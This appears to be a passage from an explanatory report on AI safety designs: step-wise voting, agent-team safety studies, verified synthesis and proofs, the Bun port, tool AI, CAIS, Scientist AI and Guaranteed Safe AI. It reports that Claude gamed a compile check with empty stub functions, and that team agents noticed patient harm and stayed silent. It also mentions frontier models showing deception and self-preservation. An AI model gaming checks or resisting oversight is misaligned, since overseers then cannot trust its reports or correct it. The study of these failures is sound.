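To see why this works, suppose that the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap the right and wrong votes. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. The same ratio holds for every such pair of sequences, so it must also hold between the total chances of a right and a wrong result. That gives:

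chance that one step succeeds = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

chance that all s steps succeed = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

For a model that is right 99% of the time and a task of a million steps, the results are:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of error per step | Chance that all million steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
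| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% |

If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.99, raising the required lead k by one makes an error about 99 times less likely, while the number of votes grows slowly. The average per step is roughly k/(2p − 1), or about 4.1 when k is 4. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The steps have to be small because Meyerson and colleagues' system counts two votes as agreeing only if they match exactly, and long answers rarely do. If each vote covers m steps, the cost includes a factor of 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the accuracy on each step. At 99% accuracy, that factor is about 2.7 for 100 steps per vote and about 23,000 for 1,000.

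Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In 2025, leading reasoning models working alone usually failed beyond five or six disks. The researchers used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call gave it the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and it had to return the next move and the new position. With k set to 3, the system made every move correctly.

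It also threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format. The model got about one in 1,000 answers of normal length wrong, but about one in ten of those longer than roughly 700 tokens. A long answer usually meant the model's reasoning had become confused, so asking again was safer than trying to repair the answer.

### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula assumes that errors are independent. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two runs never went wrong on the same move. But in the full experiment, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers reduced the problem. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question between votes or using different models, so that the votes are less likely to share a mistake.

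Voting lowers accuracy when the model is more likely to be wrong than right. If the model has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and there is only one competing answer, requiring a lead of four votes cuts the chance of success to about 16%. One such step can make a million-step task fail, however reliable the other steps are. Voting also gives little protection against an instruction hidden in the input, because every voter reads the same input.

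The formula also assumes that someone already knows how to split the task. The Towers of Hanoi has a known solution that a short computer program can carry out, and the model received the strategy in advance. The experiment tested whether a model could follow a plan for a million steps without an error, not whether it could make the plan. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where agents also proposed and voted on the splits, but they describe finding good splits automatically as an open question.

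The assumption that any error is fatal is too pessimistic for many jobs. Programmers can often find and fix their mistakes later, and an AI agent can do the same if it tests its own work.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that very small steps would also make AI safer, because each agent can see and affect little, the models can be small, and agents that work separately have fewer chances to collude. These are good reasons, but the full record of steps would be too long for people to read. At ten seconds a move, one person would need about 2,900 hours to inspect the Hanoi solution. Reading a random 1% would take 29 hours and have only a 1% chance of including any particular bad move. Other programs or models would have to do most of the inspection.

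### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Christiano and colleagues expected copies of a model to be easier to organise than people, because each copy would aim only to solve its own problem, without office politics. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found a drawback to that narrow focus in *Aligning AI Teams*. When they gave the same jobs to a single agent and to teams of agents running the same model, the teams usually did worse on safety.

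One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to weigh patients' lives against money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating the required 27 while discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

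The basic team had a project manager, which split the job into eight parts, and eight programmers, which could not message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

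The models ranked differently on a second job, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another job.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem for someone else. They had another model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. Some noticed that the program was sending sick patients home but said nothing because the fault was outside their own part.

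They also tried several remedies. The table shows how many percentage points each one added to the basic team's safety score, averaged across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with both a specification and a lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |

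One of the eight programmers was the safety lead, who was responsible for the complete program and could change any part of it. This worked well for sepsis but did almost nothing for the recommender when used alone. The combination was the most reliable remedy. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system.

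The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is strong on the sepsis job. After Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. On the recommender, the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the advantage, and this could have been chance. The researchers also did not control which agents tested or fixed anything, so the analysis cannot prove that these behaviours caused the difference.

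A higher safety score is not always better, either. A program that treated every patient would get a perfect score and cost $4,000 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's balance as their target, which is reasonable for comparing teams but does not show that the balance is right.

In a third experiment, teams of agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with predatory lending or evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised the score above the single agent's. The difference between teams and single agents was mostly smaller with the other models. All five models were Anthropic's, so teams built on other companies' models might behave differently.

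When a developer splits a large task into narrow assignments, each agent is easier to limit and inspect, but it is less likely that any agent will look after the overall result. The developer's safety lead can restore that attention by giving one agent broad access, but splitting the task was meant to avoid granting such access.

### Tasks whose parts cannot be judged separately

A solution to the Towers of Hanoi is right if every move is right. The sepsis program is different, because all eight parts can be sound and the whole program can still send sick patients home. People can at least test that program on patient records. Many tasks have no such test, and in those tasks the meaning of each part depends on the rest.

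One false claim in Ought's experiment was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which made the claim look plausible. The full review made it clear that they were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered across the text and no short quotation could show it. Another review might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. Judges also struggled to notice missing evidence. With one pass mark, Ought accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked the absence of something important.

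Ought expected that larger arguments, and rebuttals in the expert's own words, would help. They probably would where the only difficulty is the length of the evidence. It is less clear that they would help with irony or tone, because a judge may need most of the text to understand any one sentence, and a judge who is given most of the text no longer has a smaller task.

Criminals can exploit the same weakness deliberately. Srinivasan and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers combined individually safe models to carry out harmful tasks that neither model could do reliably alone. A fraudster could ask one model to summarise a company's public staff directory and another to write a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice. Each request looks ordinary, so a provider that examines it in isolation has no reason to refuse. Spotting the fraud would require connecting the two requests, which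 is difficult when they go to different companies.

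## Combining partial results into checked solutions

After a system has split a task and done the parts, it still has to turn them into one answer that works. Solution synthesis does this by generating candidates, combining partial results and checking them. A long-established form is program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to meet a stated requirement.

### The synthesis loop

1. State a specification, which says precisely what a solution must do and must not do.
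2. Generate one or more candidates for each part.
3. Run a checker, a program that accepts or rejects a result, on each candidate.
4. Use any failure to revise the candidate. An error message or a failing input often points to what has to change.
5. Assemble the accepted parts.
6. Check the whole against the original specification. If it fails, return to step 4, or to step 1 if the specification was wrong.

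In programming by example, the specification is just a list of inputs with the outputs they should produce. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt (2025), in *Shedding Light on Task Decomposition in Program Synthesis*, write it as n pairs of an input Iᵢ and an output Oᵢ. The system looks for a program p such that:

p(Iᵢ) = Oᵢ for every i from 1 to n

The checker runs p on each input and compares the results.

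A checker should test exactly what the specification requires. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) enforce half of this rule when they build practice tasks for AI agents in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*. Their checkers may test only requirements that an agent could find in its instructions or environment, since otherwise a correct solution could fail. Testing less than the specification requires is more dangerous, because the checker can then accept a wrong solution.

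### When every part passes but the whole fails

Suppose a clinic has a list of patient numbers, some of them repeated, and wants a program that reports whether a given number is on it. The system splits the job into two functions. One removes duplicates, and the other does a binary search, which checks the middle number, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the target, and continues until it finds the target or runs out of numbers.

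| Test | Input | Correct result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing repeats | 7, 3, 7, 5 | 7, 3, 5 | 7, 3, 5 |
| Searching | Is 7 in 3, 5, 7? | Yes | Yes |
| Whole program | Is 3 in 7, 3, 7, 5? | Yes | Yes |
| Whole program | Is 5 in 7, 3, 7, 5? | Yes | Yes |
| Whole program | Is 7 in 7, 3, 7, 5? | Yes | No |

In the last test, the search function receives the list 7, 3, 5 and must find 7. It compares 7 with the middle number, 3. Since 7 is larger, it discards the 3 and everything to its left, including the 7.

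Binary search works only on a list in ascending order. The test of the search function happened to use such a list, and nobody had specified that the other function must sort its output. The whole program still finds two of the three patients, so a hurried tester could miss the fault.

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare published a rule for when it is safe to join two parts. Write {P} A {Q} to mean that if P is true before program A runs, Q is true when it finishes. Then:

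if {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R}, then {P} A; B {R}

Program A has to guarantee what program B requires. Here A guarantees a list without repeats, but B requires a list in ascending order. To fix this, A must sort its output, and both specifications must state the requirement. The assembled program also needs its own check, because checking that each part guarantees what the next requires is enough only if every part's guarantee is complete and proved, and few are.

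### Tests, proofs and judges

| | Test suite | Proof checker | Human or model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What acceptance guarantees | Correct results on the inputs tried | The stated theorem holds in every case, if the checker has no relevant bug | Only that the judge approved |
| Main cost | Writing and running the tests | Writing the statement and the proof in full formal detail | Expert time, or a model judge's errors |
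| Best suited to | Software with clear expected behaviour | Mathematics and small critical programs | Reports, designs and other work that nobody can specify fully |

If a program fails on a fraction f of inputs, n randomly chosen tests all miss the fault with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. A fault that affects one input in 1,000 would go undetected in 1,000 random tests about 37% of the time and in 5,000 tests about 0.7% of the time. Real test suites can do better than random tests because programmers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, but they can also do worse because programmers overlook other inputs.

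A proof also covers inputs nobody thought of. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of AI agents translated the proof of that theorem, which Andrew Wiles completed in the 1990s, into Lean. The agents worked from a graph of smaller theorems, proved them and assembled the results, and Lean then checked the finished proof. The agents took a little under two weeks in August 2026 and produced about six billion tokens of output. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines.

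Proof checkers can have bugs too. The security company Trail of Bits found one that made Lean accept a very short bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Running a second, independently written checker is a sensible precaution because it probably has different bugs. Anthropic did this for its full proof.

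A judge is needed where nobody can write an adequate specification. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one such test, the Remote Labor Index. People compare an AI agent's freelance work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept the agent's work. No test suite could do that for an architectural drawing. But judges can disagree, as Ought's did about film reviews, and experts' time is expensive. A model judge costs much less, though it may make the same mistakes as the model it judges.

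### Separating the splitter from the solver

When a system splits a task and solves the parts, its final score doesn't show which skill produced the success. Zenkner and colleagues separated the two skills in ExeDec, a 2023 program-synthesis system with two neural networks. A subgoal model predicts the next intermediate result, and a synthesiser writes a one-function program to produce it. ExeDec runs that program, updates the task with the output, and repeats.

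The researchers removed the subgoal model and gave the synthesiser the final target at every step. They allowed this reduced system, REGISM, as many synthesiser calls as ExeDec. On tasks that manipulate lists of numbers, REGISM did much better than a single call to the synthesiser. Apart from tasks that needed longer programs than any in training, it was only slightly worse than ExeDec on average. ExeDec was clearly better on those longer tasks and on tasks that combined kinds of function the networks had only seen separately. In some other categories, splitting the task made no difference or lowered the score.

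Zenkner and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from repeatedly writing a small program, running it and continuing from the result. ExeDec often split list tasks into more steps than necessary, which gave the synthesiser extra chances to correct earlier mistakes.

That conclusion rests on a comparison the researchers ran only on lists, where the subgoal model was weak. On text-manipulation tasks, the model's splits mostly matched the intended ones, so removing it might have hurt performance more. Both networks were also small and specialised, so the study provides little evidence about how much a modern language model gains from planning. It does suggest that before crediting decomposition for a good result, a developer should try the same number of attempts without it.

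One of ExeDec's solutions also shows how a checker can accept the wrong program. The task was to compute a running maximum, which replaces each number in a list with the largest so far. The specification consisted of three examples, each with two numbers, such as [42, −48] becoming [42, 42]. ExeDec sorted the list into [−48, 42], then took the larger number at each position in the original and sorted lists, which gives [42, 42]. This method works for any list of two numbers, so the program met the specification. But for [3, 1, 2] it gives [3, 2, 3], while the running maximum is [3, 3, 3].

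### A machine-checked counterexample

A proof checker lets readers accept an argument from an untrusted author, because the checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the argument. This is useful for AI-written mathematics, which can be long, plausible and wrong.

Experts had already made mistakes on the invariant subspace problem. An operator here is a rule that moves the points of a space in a linear way, and an invariant subspace is a smaller flat part of the space that the rule maps into itself. Every operator on a complex space with a finite number of dimensions greater than one has an invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. The problem was whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, where lengths and angles still make sense, has a closed one. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*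 (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, recounts that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced in 2013 that the answer was yes, but withdrew their paper after other mathematicians found a gap days later.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, which proves that the answer is no. Claude built a counterexample from blocks. It started with simple operators on finite-dimensional spaces, extended them to larger and larger spaces, and took the limit. It also used a partial result, a construction from OpenAI's work on an easier version of the problem, which it read on 5 November. That construction kept the blocks separate. Claude instead linked copies of the same block with small disturbances, and it had a proof by 14 November.

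The Lean version has no unproved steps and uses only the three standard axioms, and two outside checkers accepted its main theorems. But no machine checks that the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. Anthropic itself lists the differences. For example, the operator in Lean is a limit in a weaker sense, and one estimate has an extra factor of two. Neither difference affects the conclusion that such an operator exists.

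*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), an outside review by Go Check Yourself, therefore examined the statement as well as the proof. The reviewers rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three checkers, using a version of Lean released after the bug fix. They then traced each definition in the statement to confirm that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that counterexamples exist in the wider class of Banach spaces, so a careless statement could have made an old result look like a breakthrough.

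Go Check Yourself also deliberately removed the word "closed" from the statement. That word requires a subspace to contain its limit points, and the theorem is false without it. Lean rejected the proof of the altered version. Other projects could run the same test with little effort. If a proof still passes after someone deletes an essential condition, the formal statement probably doesn't mean what its author intended.

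### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Large programs rarely come with a complete formal specification, but an old version of the program can serve as one. Bun is a widely used toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, another programming language. Bun's test suite was written in a third language, so the same tests could check both versions.

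*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using a series of loops to translate Bun into Rust. After three hours of discussion with Sumner, Claude wrote a guide for translating common patterns. Claude tried the process on three files, then translated all 1,448. One copy of Claude wrote each piece, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, which made them less likely to repeat its mistakes.

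None of the code worked at first. The compiler, which turns source code into a program that can run, reported about 16,000 errors, and up to 64 copies of Claude worked through them. The tests came next, and two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On one Linux system, the suite contained 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the new version after 11 days, once every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that none was being skipped. The model use cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

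The process also included a check that was too weak. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some troublesome functions with empty ones, which the compiler accepted. Sumner noticed that such workarounds often came with long comments, and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. The test suite would probably have caught many of the empty functions later, but correcting the process early saved work.

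In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects to relying so heavily on the tests. He asks why a suite that missed so many bugs in the old code should be good enough for a million new lines that people had mostly not reviewed. Kelley and Sumner both have an interest in the dispute, since Kelley had fallen out with Sumner, and Sumner's company now belongs to Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

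Kelley is right that passing the tests did not show that the port was correct. By July, Sumner had counted 19 new faults, all since fixed. In one case, a line of code was inside a check that Rust removes from the released version, so a feature that worked for developers broke for users. In another, a temporary number left in the code cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272. Evidently none of the tests stored enough names to exceed the new limit, though some real projects did.

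The port had other protections besides the tests. The reviewers compared the new code with the old, and Rust's compiler rejects several kinds of memory error that Zig allows and that had caused many of Bun's crashes. The new version also fixed 128 bugs that Sumner's team could reproduce in the old one. The port was therefore a reasonable risk for a developer toolkit that its team could repair quickly, but nineteen faults found after release would be much harder to accept in software for a pacemaker.

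### Research work without an automatic checker

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tried using models for some of its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to people. Grading this way takes more effort than running a benchmark, but it can cover work that no program can grade. In October the two best models scored 65% on average.

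*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further round in November with six models. None met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and missed key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

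That preference breaks the synthesis loop. A failed test gives a model a reason to revise, but a weak research plan produces no error message. If the model then rates its own plan highly, it keeps the first attempt. Using a model judge in place of the missing checker would not help much if the judge had the same preference.

The contrast with mathematics does not prove that the lack of a checker caused the poor results. Research planning also requires background knowledge and a sense of what is worth finding out, and the tests reflect one organisation's standards. But the preference for weaker work is a specific fault that would limit even a model that could generate excellent candidates.

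Checking the parts of an office project separately can also overstate how well a model did. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes 91 projects that each required a model to sift through thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5, since superseded, met a larger share of the individual criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of the projects. The share of projects that met every criterion would matter more to a client who needs the whole report to be right.

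### What a specification leaves out

The main limit on these methods is that a checker can prove only that a solution meets its specification. It is possible to define exactly what it means for a list to be in order or for a program to stay within its own memory, but nobody can yet define good medical advice or a fair hiring decision that exactly. A team can collect examples and ask judges to grade them, but those grades do not prove anything about the next case.

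Critics conclude that formal verification will stay confined to narrow components. They can add that a system may cause harm even if all of its components are proved correct, because harm can come from a requirement nobody wrote down or from how people use the system. General-purpose AI has so many uses that any list of requirements will always leave something out.

The reply is that proof is most needed for critical components, and many of these are narrow enough to specify. In the earlier example of the agent that pays a company's invoices but must not change suppliers' bank details, the company can put a small program between the language model and the bank, and prove that no sequence of requests from the model can change those details. It does not need to prove anything about the model itself. Unlike a test suite, the proof would assure the company against attacks nobody had thought of,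 as long as they had to go through the program.

Verification can also cover most of a very large program while proving only a narrow property. Rust's compiler enforces memory rules across most of Bun's roughly 780,000 lines without any specification of what Bun is for. About 4% of the code is in blocks where programmers can bypass some of those rules, and a mistake there can still damage the rest.

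The reply is convincing for harms that a company can prevent by forbidding particular actions, but much weaker when the harm comes from an action the system must be allowed to take. This is why proposals to require proofs for a whole AI system depend on someone specifying the harm. The invoice agent must be able to make payments, so it could still pay a convincing invoice from a fraudster even though the proof about bank details remained valid.

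## System designs that limit autonomy or generality

A small, formally verified program between an invoice agent and a bank limits what one agent can do. Four proposals would go further by changing the kind of system developers build, so that no autonomous agent has an unrestricted ability to do most intellectual work.

### The case for tool AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in his 2025 essay "Keep the Future Human" that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy, generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. AlphaFold is extremely capable but works only on biological molecules. A chatbot that only answers questions may be general and capable, but a person decides what to do with the answers. Aguirre wants developers to build tools like these and avoid systems with all three properties.

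The proposal doesn't specify a particular architecture. The tool passes its output to a person, who supplies whatever the tool lacks, usually the decision to act. The claimed safety benefit is that people stay in control, because a system that lacks one of the three properties cannot outmanoeuvre them by itself.

The claim holds only while the system lacks the property left out of its design, and autonomy is easy to add. A short program can prompt a chatbot for the next step towards a goal, carry out that step, return the result and prompt it again. This loop makes the chatbot an agent without changing any of its parameters. Companies already sell such agents, and Casper and Mindermann report that the number and autonomy of these agents rose sharply in 2025. Aguirre's approach therefore needs law as well as design, and he proposes caps on computing power and strict liability for systems that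 combine all three properties. The case for tool AI is strongest for narrow systems, because generality is harder to add than autonomy. For example, running AlphaFold in a similar loop would not enable it to write phishing emails.

### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes keeping generality but spreading it across many systems, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service might draw on superhuman knowledge of history and engineering, but each job ends once the text is translated.

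Some services do work for users, while others develop new services. When a user asks for something new, the development services clarify the request, propose a design, then build and test it. The finished service does not modify itself. Its performance data go back to the development services, which may release a better version. Self-driving cars already work much like this. The manufacturer pools data from the whole fleet, trains the software centrally and can test each update before release.

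Drexler claims that this design is safer because the services together can do any task, although none of them needs an open-ended goal or the ability to rewrite itself. Developers can test each service separately, limit what it knows or remembers, and have independently built services check one another's work for faults. Drexler also expects efficiency to help, since a service optimised for its task would not spend computation on unrelated plans such as taking over the world.

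This approach works only if the bounded parts form a safe system together. Drexler concedes that interacting services might behave like an unintended agent, and that no "bright line" separates safe services from unsafe agents. The sepsis experiment showed a simpler failure, in which agents with narrow jobs neglected the overall result.

People also have to prefer services to agents. Drexler argues that autonomous general agents offer "no compelling value", because services that can build other services could do anything such an agent could. Bayesian Investor's *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) gives the counterexample of an owner who wants a business empire. Running one company is already hard to describe as a bounded service. This owner stops managing, invests in many companies, and rewards those that maximise long-term profit, without trying hard to predict what each will spend on research.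 An AI that did this job would have no clear limit on its resources. This is a good objection because the owner is paying to avoid specifying and supervising the tasks. Drexler himself says that AI systems built to maximise money would present "particularly difficult problems".

Nobody has built Comprehensive AI Services as a single project, so the best evidence is how the industry has developed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits Drexler in his newsletter Import AI (2026) with foreseeing that powerful AI would first arrive as many interacting services. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that the 2019 report neglected foundation models, which developers train once and adapt to many tasks, and gave the impression that each task would have its own model trained from scratch. Drexler's restatement, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, applies the idea to large language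 models and treats general intelligence as a property of the whole system of services. This keeps the definition compatible with foundation models but weakens the safety argument, because if one model runs the translator, the programmer and the reviewer, the reviewer may share the others' mistakes.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio proposes building general AI that has no goals of its own. LawZero (2025), the non-profit organisation he founded, began work in response to signs of deception and self-preservation in frontier models. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) attribute such behaviour to the way developers train AI. Training a model to imitate people may give it human drives, and reinforcement learning may teach it to seek power or tamper with its rewards. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would explain what it observes and estimate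 probabilities.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in three stages.

1. **Labelling the data.** Software separates established facts from claims. A press release that calls a drug safe becomes "the manufacturer said that the drug is safe". Whether the drug really is safe becomes a separate statement, whose truth is unknown.
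2. **Prediction.** A neural network, the Predictor, estimates how likely a statement is to be true. For a hard question, an Explainer first proposes other statements that bear on it, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor judges those too and combines the results.
3. **Release.** Ordinary code, which people can audit, asks the Predictor how likely an answer is to cause a specified harm. It withholds the answer if the risk is too much higher than the risk of saying nothing.

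The Predictor, Q, should come as close as possible to the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach after starting with prior beliefs P₀ and learning from a dataset Dₙ:

Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement in question and x is its context.

The release code compares risks using log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a harm with probability p. Suppose the harm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening if the system stays silent and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it answers. The log-odds rise by about 2.3, and the system withholds the answer if its threshold is lower than that. The log-odds rise by the same amount when the chance goes from one in a billion to one in 100 million, so a low threshold could block many useful answers because of very unlikely harms.

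The main safety property is that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. It even forbids developers to choose between saved versions of the model by comparing how they performed after release. Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, so Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on that risk:

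chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when all the Predictors that training might start from are grouped by their score on the training objective. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 10,000. If C is a million, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out.

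Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, which random variation would rarely produce. The argument for a small C is weaker. Training does not directly favour dangerous Predictors, but it might favour them through some accidental correlation. The safety claim depends on the theorem's assumption that this effect is limited.

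The guarantee also concerns what the data support, which may differ from the truth. If nothing in the data suggests that a chemical is toxic, even an ideal Predictor could predict that it is harmless.

The case for Scientist AI is so far mainly mathematical. Bengio and colleagues list what the labelling software must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

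### When a predictor starts to act

Aguirre's chatbot problem also applies to the Predictor, because someone could ask it which action would most probably achieve a goal, carry out the action, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues reply that any agency would then be in code that people can read and restrict, and that the Predictor would check each action for harm. This would help a careful developer, but a criminal could leave out the check. The safety case does not cover deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the Predictor, although LawZero is now researching such agents.

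A prediction can also influence events without any loop. Suppose a widely trusted election forecast is self-fulfilling, so that a forecast of 80% makes a candidate's chance of winning 80%, and a forecast of 20% makes it 20%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so a system that selects forecasts only for accuracy has no basis for choosing between them, yet the choice may decide the election.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested either withholding the forecast or asking the system about an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence. The 2026 design lets the release code select between self-consistent forecasts using explicit criteria that people can audit. The Predictor therefore does not make the choice, but whoever writes the criteria gains some influence over the election.

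### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes allowing almost any AI system but checking its outputs before they take effect. The paper credits Drexler's earlier proposal for "open agencies", which replace a single opaque agent with a combination of human guidance and separate AI systems for planning and carrying out a task.

The framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to work out the effects of a proposed output and compares them with the specification. It then returns either a proof that the output is acceptable or an upper limit on the probability that it is not. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples from several fields.

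| Task | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| Translating software from C to Rust | Permitted inputs and what an attacker can do | The two versions behave alike, and the new one has no security flaws of specified kinds |
| Driving a car | Roads, weather, the vehicle and other road users | Ranked driving rules, with a smaller core set for a backup system |
| Screening DNA orders | How molecular structures relate to disease | Reject sequences that could help make pathogens or toxins, and accept beneficial ones |

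The claimed safety property is a numerical guarantee like those regulators require for aircraft and nuclear plants. Testing alone cannot provide this guarantee for a system that may meet new situations or recognise when it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

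The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, and critics object that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that the calculation can include the model's own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps but less than 1% for 50,000. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues.

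Their second reply is that an AI able to carry out a complicated catastrophic plan would itself need accurate predictions, so accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a plan can succeed by relying on a few predictable facts, while a safety proof has to cover every way an output might cause harm.

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI also point out that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is their best reply, because a regulator can challenge an explicit assumption. But it is a better argument for using the method than for calling the resulting safety "guaranteed".

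People are especially hard to model. Instead of predicting one behaviour, the model can list a range of behaviours, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for all of them. The range has to be chosen carefully, because if it includes pedestrians stepping in front of a car at any moment, no moving car can be proved safe.

While running, the system should also check for signs that its world model is wrong. Switching off a car's controller on a motorway would be dangerous, so a simpler backup has to take over and bring the car to a safe stop.

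### How Safeguarded AI changed course

In mid-2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, began putting these ideas into practice in a £59 million programme led by Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned to use AI in areas such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. It hoped that success would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verified its outputs.

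In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the next phase of its machine-learning work shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because general frontier models would soon have many of the skills the specialised team was meant to develop. ARIA moved the phase's £18 million to software tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

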